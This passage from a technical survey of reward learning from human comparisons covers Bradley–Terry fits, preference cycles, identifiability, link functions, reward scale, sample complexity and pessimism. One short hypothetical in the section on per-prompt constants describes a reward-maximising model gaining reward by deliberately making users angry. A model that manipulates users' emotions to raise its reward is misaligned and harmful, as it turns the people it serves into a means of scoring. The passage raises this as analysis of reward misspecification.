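$$C + \mathbb{E}_{x,\{y,y'\}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

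The number $C$ does not depend on $\hat r$. The second term is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the predicted one, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. With unlimited data, fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, where closeness depends on which pairs people compared.

In the cycle, the fitted rewards depend on how often people compare each pair. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. If they compare A with B and B with C nine times as often as C with A, the best fit gives A the highest reward. It predicts that 62% prefer A to B, 62% prefer B to C and 73% prefer A to C, although only 33% actually prefer A to C. If a different pair were the rare one, B or C would get the highest reward instead,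 even with everyone's preferences unchanged.

Xing shows that the fitted model can rank responses in the wrong order even when every majority is right. Suppose that 55% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, and that people compare the pairs equally often. The majorities give the order A, B, C. But the best fit matches each response's average number of wins, and B wins more often than A because 90% prefer it to C. The fitted model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 57% prefer B to A.

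Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. In his model the choice sharpness $\beta$ varies from pair to pair, because some differences are easier to notice than others. If B and C give contradictory dates, a labeller will probably check and find C's mistake, but may miss it when comparing C with A, which doesn't mention the date. An even split can therefore mean either that two responses are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to see. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it always means the former. A choice sharpness that is the same for every pair doesn't cause this problem, because it only multiplies all the rewards by a constant.

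Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition on how the data arise that guarantees a Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose that, given the prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. The odds that $y$ rather than $y'$ is the winner of a pair are then

$$\frac{p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)\,p_-(y \mid x)},$$

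so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly with $r(x,y) = \log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$. A developer can arrange this by having a good model write all the winners and a bad model write all the losers. The learned reward then measures how much likelier the good model is to write a response than the bad one, which is what people want only to the extent that the good model is good in every respect.

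Independence between the preferred and rejected responses is sufficient for a single reward function to represent people's comparisons, but it isn't necessary. When a person picks the better of two sampled responses, the loser depends on the winner, since a strong response can lose only to a stronger one or by mistake. The Bradley–Terry model may still describe those choices perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues suggest being suspicious of the model when the dependence is strong, for instance when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

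A test of the projection result used synthetic data with 16 items and two sets of preferences. One set satisfied the Bradley–Terry model, and the other violated it but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second, where even the closest fit differs from the true preferences.

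### Error that a larger network cannot remove

Wills and colleagues measure how badly preferences break the triangle condition and how much harm this does. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their argument also applies to reward models, because both methods predict preferences from differences between scores.

Their measure, the triangle-curl, is the average squared sum around a random triangle:

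$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell(Y_1,Y_2) + \ell(Y_2,Y_3) + \ell(Y_3,Y_1)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the three responses are independent draws for the same prompt. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model (ignoring events of probability zero). Let $\mathcal{L}(r)$ be the expected loss of a reward function $r$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss of a predictor that knows every preference probability. For any class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that a model can represent,

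$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta r - \Delta \bar r\big)^2\Big] + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between two responses, and $\bar r(y)$ is the average log-odds of $y$ against a random alternative. The first term on the right measures the failure of realisability, and a larger network can make it as small as desired. The second term depends only on the preferences. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2 \mathcal{I}/6$, so when the triangle-curl is positive, some error remains however large the network is.

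The bound is close to the actual excess loss in both examples above. Suppose each draw is equally likely to be A, B or C, so that a third of the pairs compare a response with itself. For the cycle, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.96, the upper bound with an unlimited network is 0.040, and the excess loss of the best fit is 0.038. For the consistent ordering with 60% majorities, the bound and the excess loss are both about 0.0015. The cycle's excess loss is about 26 times as large because its sum around the triangle is about five times as large and the excess loss grows with the square of that sum.

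With $n$ comparisons rather than unlimited data, the bound has additional finite-data terms that shrink as $n$ grows. These terms also tend to grow with the size of the network, so enlarging it reduces one source of error but may increase another. The bound is too loose to be of much use at realistic scales. With 30,000 comparisons and scores limited to between −2 and 2, one of the finite-data terms alone is 0.063 at 95% confidence, more than the entire structural error from the cycle. Wills and colleagues leave estimating $\mathcal{I}$ from data to future work. They also exclude unanimous preferences, because the log-odds would be infinite.

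Log loss is hard to interpret, so Wills and colleagues translate it into accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model favours the response that the person chose. Write $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ for the highest accuracy possible given the randomness of people's choices. A standard result from classification theory, known as a calibration inequality, gives

$$\mathrm{Acc}^* - \mathrm{Acc}(r) \le \sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}.$$

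An excess loss of 0.01 thus lowers accuracy by at most 14 percentage points, and an excess loss of 0.0001 by at most 1.4. Excess loss need not lower accuracy at all. In the consistent ordering, the best fit has excess loss but still gets the order right, so it loses no accuracy.

A trained policy can have high accuracy in this sense without writing better responses. For DPO, a prediction is correct if the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response 1% of the time and the other 10%, and the trained policy gives them 0.5% and 2% of the time. The ratio has risen from 0.1 to 0.25, so the prediction counts as correct, even though the preferred response has become rarer and is still the less likely of the two. The remaining 8.5 percentage points of probability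 have moved to other responses, which may be better or worse than either.

### Richer representations expose more cycles

A reward model does not score text directly. A language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer converts the embedding into a score. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess loss of a reward model exactly into two parts:

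$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \tilde P)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde P \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

$P$ is the true preference probability, pooled over labellers, and $\tilde P$ is its average over all pairs with the same embedding. The first part, the embedding loss, measures the information the embedding discards. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any reward function.

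Suppose the embedding cannot distinguish A from C in the cycle. Labellers prefer A to B two-thirds of the time and C to B one-third of the time, so the merged response ties with B. Every preference visible through the embedding is then 50–50, so a constant reward fits perfectly and the agreement cost is zero. The entire excess is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but it makes the cycle visible, and the agreement cost then equals the same total excess.

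Dong and colleagues prove that the mean squared error behind the embedding loss cannot grow as the embedding gains dimensions, provided that each richer embedding keeps every distinction the previous one made. They also prove that a lower bound on the weighted frequency of the cycles cannot fall, although the frequency itself might. Their bound on the total excludes reward functions that predict larger majorities than the data contain, which can exclude the best fit. For example, in the consistent ordering with 60% majorities, the best fit predicts 63% for A over C.

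Dong and colleagues looked for the trade-off in three datasets of human preferences. Jester has people's ratings of jokes, Sushi their rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench their choices between chatbot responses in multi-turn conversations. For Jester and Sushi, they converted the ratings and rankings into preference probabilities. They embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders, varied the number of dimensions and fitted one score to each group of items that shared an embedding. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though they say only that this may be true for MT-Bench.

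The falling and rising parts support the theory better than the minimum does. If a richer embedding keeps every old distinction, all the earlier reward functions are still available, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. A minimum in the middle therefore suggests that the fitting was incomplete or that some distinctions were lost. With limited data, a richer embedding can also do worse by fitting noise, even without any cycles. The results give a reason to expect diminishing returns from richer reward models, but a much weaker reason to make them deliberately coarse.

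### How often real comparisons break the condition

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, includes a count of contradictory judgements by language models. Their choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates matter for AI feedback, but random errors produce cycles even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so the rates don't show how far the judges depart from it. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), the experimenters deliberately created cycles by judging each pair of responses on a different criterion, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for the next. Their data therefore show how cycles can arise but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

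A test of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model has to distinguish departures from the model from noise. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) constructs such a test and works out how much data it needs. With $n$ items and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Preference datasets for RLHF are badly suited to such testing because each prompt has only a few responses and usually one judgement per pair. Public leaderboards are much better suited because they collect many votes on the same pairs of models.

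The largest such test uses Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models. For models from different developers, the odds from direct votes closely matched the odds implied by their results against shared opponents. For related models, direct votes favoured the stronger model by more than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes on newer models showed the same tendency.

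Similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters may be comparing them on the few details where they differ. The violation is modest. The log-odds from the Llama figures sum to about 0.19 around the loop, compared with 2.08 for the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

Xing also found a cyclic component in Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise could explain, so one score per language model does not represent the votes exactly. But there is little sign that cycles matter for prediction. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, more flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles, reduced the loss on new votes by at most 0.0002 per vote, from about 1.05, and did worse on pairs of language models that were absent from their training data.

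These results concern models, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. An Arena score averages over prompts, and averaging can break the triangle condition even if it holds for every prompt separately, so a violation between models may not carry over to responses. It still might, because RLHF often compares two samples from one policy, which are about as similar as responses get.

Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Choices between two summaries from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as the model predicted. In the part of the data used for training, the ratio was only 1.02, and its confidence interval included 1. More similar summaries also produced less decisive choices, the reverse of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues judge the test inconclusive, so the size of the violation in reward-model training data remains unknown.

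## What comparisons reveal about the reward, given unlimited data

Suppose people's comparisons come from a reward function $r^*$ through a known link function, and there are enough of them to give every preference probability exactly. A developer may still be unable to recover $r^*$, because several reward functions can produce the same probabilities. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. The reward function is often not identifiable from comparisons, but this does no harm if all the reward functions that produce these probabilities lead to the same policy.

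### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general test. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. If $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, no amount of such data can distinguish the two reward functions. They treat a use of the reward as another function $g$, such as the one that returns a reward function's best policies. The data are good enough for that use exactly when $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$ always implies $g(r_1) = g(r_2)$.

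For a one-step chatbot, logistic comparisons of responses to the same prompt $x$ determine the reward up to a constant $b(x)$. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt but doesn't affect which policy is best. It would matter if a developer used the raw scores for something else, such as deciding which prompts the model should decline to answer.

These constants become dangerous if the model can influence later turns of the conversation. Suppose labellers compare only single replies to the same conversation so far, and judge each reply on its own merits. A reward function that adds 10 to $r^*$ for every reply to an angry user would fit their choices as well as $r^*$ does. A model that maximised total reward over the conversation could then gain by making users angry. Ouyang and colleagues' one-step set-up avoids the problem. If a model plans over a conversation, labellers have to compare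 longer stretches of behaviour to determine the constants.

### What comparisons of trajectories leave open

Comparisons of whole trajectories still leave some freedom to move credit between steps. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state (with 0 for states that end the episode). Potential shaping replaces the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

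$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a chatbot asks a clarifying question, worth 0, and then gives a good answer, worth 1, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. If the state between the two has a potential of 1 and all others have 0, the question becomes worth 0.9 and the answer 0. The return is 0.9 either way. Along any trajectory, the potentials cancel except for the one at the start. So if all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same constant and no comparison changes. The best policies don't change either.

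The reward can also change through positive scaling or masking. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Masking changes rewards freely, but only on transitions that are impossible, meaning the environment never produces them, or unreachable, meaning they cannot occur in any episode that begins in a starting state. Skalse and colleagues use these changes to describe what five kinds of comparison leave undetermined about the reward.

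| Theorem | What people compare | Noise in choices | What the comparisons leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | trajectory fragments of any length | logistic, known $\beta$ | rewards on impossible transitions |
| 3.9 | full trajectories from a starting state | logistic, known $\beta$ | potential shaping with equal starting potentials; rewards on unreachable transitions |
| 3.10 | trajectory fragments of any length | none | scaling and rewards on impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
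| 3.11 | full trajectories from a starting state | none | everything listed for Theorem 3.9, plus scaling, and sometimes more |
| 3.12 | lotteries over full trajectories, by expected return | none | everything listed for Theorem 3.9, plus scaling, and nothing more |

Theorem 3.8 leaves so little of the reward undetermined because it allows comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If a share $P$ of labellers prefers the step to the empty fragment, the step's reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, so even the reward's zero point is determined.

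Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips. If two clips have equal length, a constant added to every step's reward cancels in the comparison. That constant can reverse the best policy when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. An agent that loses 1 point per step in a maze should leave quickly, while one that gains 1 point per step should stay as long as it can, yet comparisons of equal-length clips fit both rewards equally well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) discusses this problem and describes pairs of clips that reduce it. Comparing clips of different lengths would help in principle, because adding a constant $c$ to each step changes the total reward of a five-step clip by $5c$ and that of a three-step clip by $3c$ (ignoring discounting).

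In one alternative to the total-reward model, people judge a clip by how far its behaviour falls short of the best available behaviour. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), this model makes the reward easier to identify than the total-reward model does. The paper itself extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, using comparisons with four possible answers instead of two. Like Skalse and colleagues, it first finds the class of rewards that would produce the same answers, then examines what a developer can still guarantee.

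### Why noisy choices can reveal more than consistent ones

The table shows that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward function further with logistic noise than without noise, so a labeller who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Take three outcomes with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and an alternative reward function that gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. A perfectly consistent labeller ranks the outcomes in the same order under both functions, so even unlimited comparisons cannot separate the two. But the functions imply different choices under risk. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 0.5 under both functions, so the middle outcome is better than the gamble under the first and worse under the second.

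Logistic noise makes it possible to distinguish the two reward functions. With $\beta = 1$, the middle outcome beats the worst in 71% of comparisons under the first function and in about 52% under the second. A labeller picks the worse option more often when the gap in reward is small, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. In economists' terms, consistent choices give only ordinal information (the order of the outcomes), while choices with this kind of noise also give cardinal information (the sizes of the differences between them).

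Wang and colleagues use the same gamble in their Lemma 3, which covers a step-shaped link function, where the better option always wins. One action leads to the middle outcome for certain, and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the best, middle and worst outcomes fit the comparisons perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The gamble is worth −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, while the certain outcome is worth 0 under both. Therefore, even someone who knows every preference probability and every transition probability cannot determine the best policy.

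Comparisons can provide cardinal information even without noise. Skalse and colleagues give an environment with one state and two actions, worth 1 and $1 + \gamma$. A perfectly consistent person is indifferent between taking the better action once and the worse one twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Researchers can also ask people whether they prefer the middle outcome to the gamble. Theorem 3.12 covers questions of this kind, and the ambiguity that remains doesn't affect the best policy in that environment.

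If the data are consistent with several rewards that have different best policies, a developer still has to choose a policy. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust method that uses the whole set of rewards consistent with the data. One simple robust rule is to minimise the largest possible shortfall. If the middle outcome could be worth anything between 0 and 1, then choosing either it or the even gamble could fall short of the best choice by up to 0.5. Tossing a coin to pick between them reduces the largest expected shortfall to 0.25. The rule limits the shortfall but can't determine which reward is correct.

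A one-step chatbot with no penalty and no limit on what it can learn could give the top-ranked response to every prompt, so it would not need cardinal information. An agent usually does need it, because its actions have uncertain results and it must therefore choose between gambles.

### When nobody knows the link function

Inferring reward gaps from choice frequencies requires the right link function. Wang and colleagues show in their Lemma 2 that two candidate link functions are enough to leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 80%, and A beats C in 90.3%. The logistic function fits these figures if A, B and C have rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another link function, which equals $0.5 + z$ for reward differences $z$ from 0 to 0.3 and then rises with a slope of 0.516, fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

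Now suppose one action leads to B for certain and another leads to A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39. (The paper prints these two probabilities the other way round, which would make B the better choice under both rewards.) The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic rewards and 0.005 under the others, so the best action depends on the link function. Choosing the wrong action loses only about 1% of the reward gap between A and C. The lemma shows that the best policy can be indeterminate, but not that the resulting loss is large.

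More varied responses can narrow down the link function. Suppose a fourth outcome D beats B in 60% of comparisons and loses to A in 60%. The second link function fits this with a reward of 0.1 for D. Under the logistic function, D's reward would have to be 0.405 above B's and 0.405 below A's, so A would beat B in 69.2% of comparisons, not 70%. With unlimited data, this difference rules out the logistic function.

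Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, turns this into a general result for one-step problems such as chatbots. He assumes that all prompts share a single unknown link function, and that responses vary enough for triples of them to have reward gaps of many sizes. Comparisons then determine the reward up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt. The proof supposes that two reward functions fit the data through different link functions. Some increasing function $m$ must then convert the gaps of one into the gaps of the other. Because the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, $m(u+v)$ must equal $m(u) + m(v)$. When this holds for enough values of $u$ and $v$, $m$ can only multiply by a constant. This conclusion does not apply to Lemma 2 because three outcomes provide only one such sum.

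Kallus also tested three new training methods that don't assume a link function. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, DPO, which assumes a logistic link, did about as well as the new methods when the true link was logistic. It earned less reward as the true link moved further from the logistic function. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern, although two of the new methods were less stable there. Both experiments used simulated choices, so they show how much assuming the wrong link can reduce reward, but not how far people's actual choices depart from the logistic function.

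Using one link for every pair is a strong assumption. In Xing's model of limited attention, choice sharpness varies from pair to pair, so the same reward gap can produce majorities of different sizes. If the link can vary freely as long as the better response wins more than half the time, choice frequencies show which response is better but not by how much. Kallus notes that it is then generally impossible to recover a reward much more complex than a weighted sum of known features, even up to scale.

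For environments with many steps, Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid recovering the reward. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, has people compare batches of trajectories from the old and new versions, and moves in the direction that wins a majority. They use batches because a better policy can lose most single comparisons. In one of their examples, one policy always earns 1 and another earns 5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so both average 1. Suppose the second policy now takes a sure 2 in a tenth of episodes. Its average rises to 1.1, but it still wins only 28% of comparisons against the first if people always prefer the higher return.

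A large batch is close to a lottery over trajectories, so comparing the average returns of batches gives much the same information that Theorem 3.12 requires. Zhang and Ying prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary policy, meaning one that no small change improves to first order, with an error that shrinks as batches grow. This policy may not be the best one, and people may find it hard to judge the average quality of a large batch.

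In the experiments, simulated labellers compared single trajectories. On a simulated running robot, a similar algorithm that assumes logistic choices had an average return of 1,734 when that assumption was true and 1,346 when the true link was linear. Sign-SZPO averaged 1,589 and 1,542 in the same two settings, so the logistic algorithm did better by 145 when its assumption was right and worse by 196 when it was wrong.

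### The scale of the reward

Even with a logistic link, comparisons cannot separate the scale of the reward from the choice sharpness $\beta$. If 88% of labellers prefer one response, the reward gap could be 2 with $\beta = 1$ or 1 with $\beta = 2$. The scale matters when training balances reward against a KL penalty, but not when the policy only maximises reward.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1. When the best penalised policy gives one of these two responses, it gives the better one 88% of the time if their rewards differ by 2, but 73% of the time if they differ by 1. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Kallus removes this dependence on the scale of the rewards by fixing the allowed KL divergence instead of its weight. The policy then stays the same when all rewards double, because $\lambda$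 adjusts to keep the divergence within its limit. A developer still has to choose the limit, which can't be determined from the comparisons.

A limit of this kind doesn't help if the scale differs between prompts. Suppose labellers notice small differences between answers to arithmetic questions but not between pieces of medical advice. An analyst who assumes a single $\beta$ would overestimate reward differences in arithmetic relative to those in medicine. Training could then give up large improvements in medical advice for small ones in arithmetic, since the model has limited capacity and must stay close to the reference policy.

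Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, study these trade-offs between prompts. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes small improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is much worse overall. They prove that no algorithm using only records of which response won can select the best model from every possible set of feasible models. In a DPO training run, they also find that the loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples while the overall loss fell, so training does make trade-offs in practice.

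If a Bradley–Terry model with a single $\beta$ were correct, many independent judgements of each pair would resolve such trade-offs, because the model puts every reward gap on the same scale. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two majorities may be equally large even though the medical error matters more.

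Their alternative is to ask labellers how much they would pay for the better response. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such answers. Labellers reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. A model trained on these answers predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This suggests the amounts are consistent enough to learn from, but the test favours the model trained on the same kind of answer. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar always represents the same amount of value.

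### Using a learned reward in a different environment

Developers often train an agent in a simulation or a restricted environment and then deploy it somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows how badly a learned reward can fail to transfer. The theorem applies when the reward may depend on the next state and the data depend on the reward only through its average over the possible next states.

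Suppose an action succeeds half the time in training, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. Its average reward is 0.5. A reward of −52 for success and 53 for failure has the same average, so data of this kind cannot rule it out. If the action succeeds 60% of the time after deployment, its true average is 0.6, but the alternative reward gives −10. The theorem generalises this to every state and action where the transition probabilities change. For any set of values for these actions in the new environment, some reward function produces those values and still fits the training data perfectly.

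The proof amounts to solving two equations for each such action, one fixing the average reward under the old probabilities and the other fixing it under the new ones. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a perverse reward. The choice among fitting rewards depends on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies, so any guarantee of transfer would have to come from those tendencies and not from the data.

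Demonstrations meet the second condition because an expert chooses an action before knowing its result. Comparisons of trajectories do not meet it if labellers see the outcomes, since someone who compares a success with a failure directly reveals the difference between their rewards. For logistic comparisons with a known $\beta$, a change of environment therefore leaves the reward undetermined only on transitions that could not occur in training, apart from the harmless shaping. This may still matter for agents. If an agent is trained without access to email and later gains it, the training comparisons contain no direct evidence about which messages it should send.

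The second condition can hold for comparisons if labellers judge actions without seeing their results. For example, a labeller who compares two plans has to estimate how each would turn out. If the plans are carried out in circumstances other than those the labeller assumed, the comparisons no longer show how good the plans are.

The theorem doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, because different next states then have no separate rewards. The usual one-step model of a chatbot has this form, with a reward $r(x,y)$ for each response. Its counterpart of an unreachable transition is a response that nobody compares, and Rawat likewise notes that comparisons identify reward differences only on the responses they cover. But Skalse and colleagues warn that leaving out the next state assumes that the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose people want technical advice to solve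 the user's problem. Then $r(x,y)$ is an average over the users whom labellers had in mind, even though the same advice may be worth less to beginners than to experts.

Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from more than one environment to reduce the ambiguity. In the example with the uncertain action, the average reward is 0.5 in an environment where the action succeeds 50% of the time and 0.6 in one where it succeeds 60% of the time. Only the true rewards, 1 for success and 0 for failure, are consistent with both averages.

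## How many comparisons are needed, and on which responses

Real datasets contain finitely many comparisons, so they only give estimates of the preference probabilities, and the fitted reward differs from $r^*$ even when unlimited data would identify it. The size of the error depends on how many comparisons people made and which responses they compared. The analysis is simplest when developers collect all comparisons before training begins.

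### The error of a fitted reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analyse this case under the Bradley–Terry model in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. For a language model, $\phi(x,y)$ would be the embedding of the prompt and response, and the weights $\theta$ would be the reward model's final layer. They also limit the size of the features and weights, which limits how far two rewards can differ. As in Wang and colleagues' theorem, let $\alpha$ be the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible difference.

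Write $\Delta\hat r_i$ and $\Delta r^*_i$ for the fitted and true reward gaps between the two responses in comparison $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood fit satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\Delta \hat r_i - \Delta r^*_i\big)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. The left side is the typical error in the reward gap over the pairs in the dataset, and four times as many comparisons halve the bound on it.

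The proof bounds the error in the estimated weights using the slope and curvature of the average loss. If the frequencies of people's choices matched their probabilities exactly, the slope at the true weights would be zero. Randomness in the choices makes it of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead. The loss has curvature of at least $\alpha$ along every direction in which the compared responses differ, so its minimum is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}/\alpha$ from the true weights.

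Working through the proof with explicit constants gives a bound of about $\sqrt{d/n}/(2\alpha)$ when $d$ is large. For a reward model with 4,096 features, a common embedding size, and a target error of 0.1, the bound requires about 2.6 million independent comparisons if no two rewards differ by more than 1. If they can differ by 5, it requires 2.3 billion, because $\alpha$ is 30 times smaller. The second figure is too high for most datasets, since it treats labellers as nearly unanimous on every pair. But even if labellers split almost evenly on every pair, which is the best case for measuring reward differences, standard statistical theory gives about 1.6 million.

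The bound also gives no guarantee for responses unlike those in the dataset. For example, if the two responses in every pair had the same length, the weight on length would not affect the left side of the bound and could take any value.

### One unlucky vote

Zhu and colleagues use this gap to construct a counterexample in their Theorem 3.9. It has one prompt and four responses, each with two features that matter. (A third feature is zero for all four responses and is included only to satisfy a technical convention.) The true weights on the two features are −1 and 0.1, so D is the best response.

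| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after an unlucky vote | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | −2.6 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The fitted rewards and the scores in the last column are for 10,000 comparisons. The argument runs as follows.

1. People compare A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once. Nobody compares D with anything.
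2. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the $n-1$ votes measure its weight more and more precisely. The vote between B and C is the only evidence about the first weight.
3. B is worse than C by 1, so it should lose, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 27% of the time.
4. If B wins, the fit makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, which is about 1.4 instead of −1.
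5. A and B now have the highest fitted rewards. A policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward picks one of them and falls short of D by at least 1.

The expected suboptimality is therefore at least about 0.26, and the theorem states a weaker bound of 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The printed proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, but the conclusion also holds for fewer. After the unlucky vote, the policy picks A or B whenever the first fitted weight is positive. The limit on the weights can force that weight to zero or below only if six or more votes compare A and B and nearly all favour A, which has a probability of at most about 2%.

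The error bound still holds. The fitted gap between B and C is wrong by about 2.4, but that pair is one of $n$, so the root-mean-square error over the dataset is $2.4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.024 for 10,000 comparisons. A developer who judged the reward model by its average accuracy on similar data would miss this error.

The example depends on people comparing B with C only once, however large $n$ becomes. If even 1% of the comparisons were between B and C, the mistake would disappear as the dataset grew. The mistake therefore comes from trusting a fitted reward equally everywhere, not from maximum likelihood itself. This problem is hard to avoid with language, because any dataset of text contains some features that appear in only one or two comparisons.

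### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism means scoring each policy by the lowest expected reward still plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a confidence set around the fitted weights, large enough to contain the true weights with high probability. They choose the policy whose lowest expected reward over that set is highest.

How much a policy's score drops depends on its coverage. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the policy's responses, $v$ a fixed baseline, and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top$ over the dataset, where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in features within comparison $i$. Define

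$$\kappa(\pi) = \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

The quantity $\kappa$ measures how far the policy's responses lie from the baseline, in units of the differences that people compared. With C as the baseline and 10,000 comparisons, $\kappa$ is about 1 for D and about 100 for A and B. If the discount is two standard errors, it is 0.04 for D and 4 for A and B. Subtracting it gives the scores in the table, where D now ranks first even after the unlucky vote.

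Theorem 3.2 of the same paper bounds the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\kappa(\pi^*).$$

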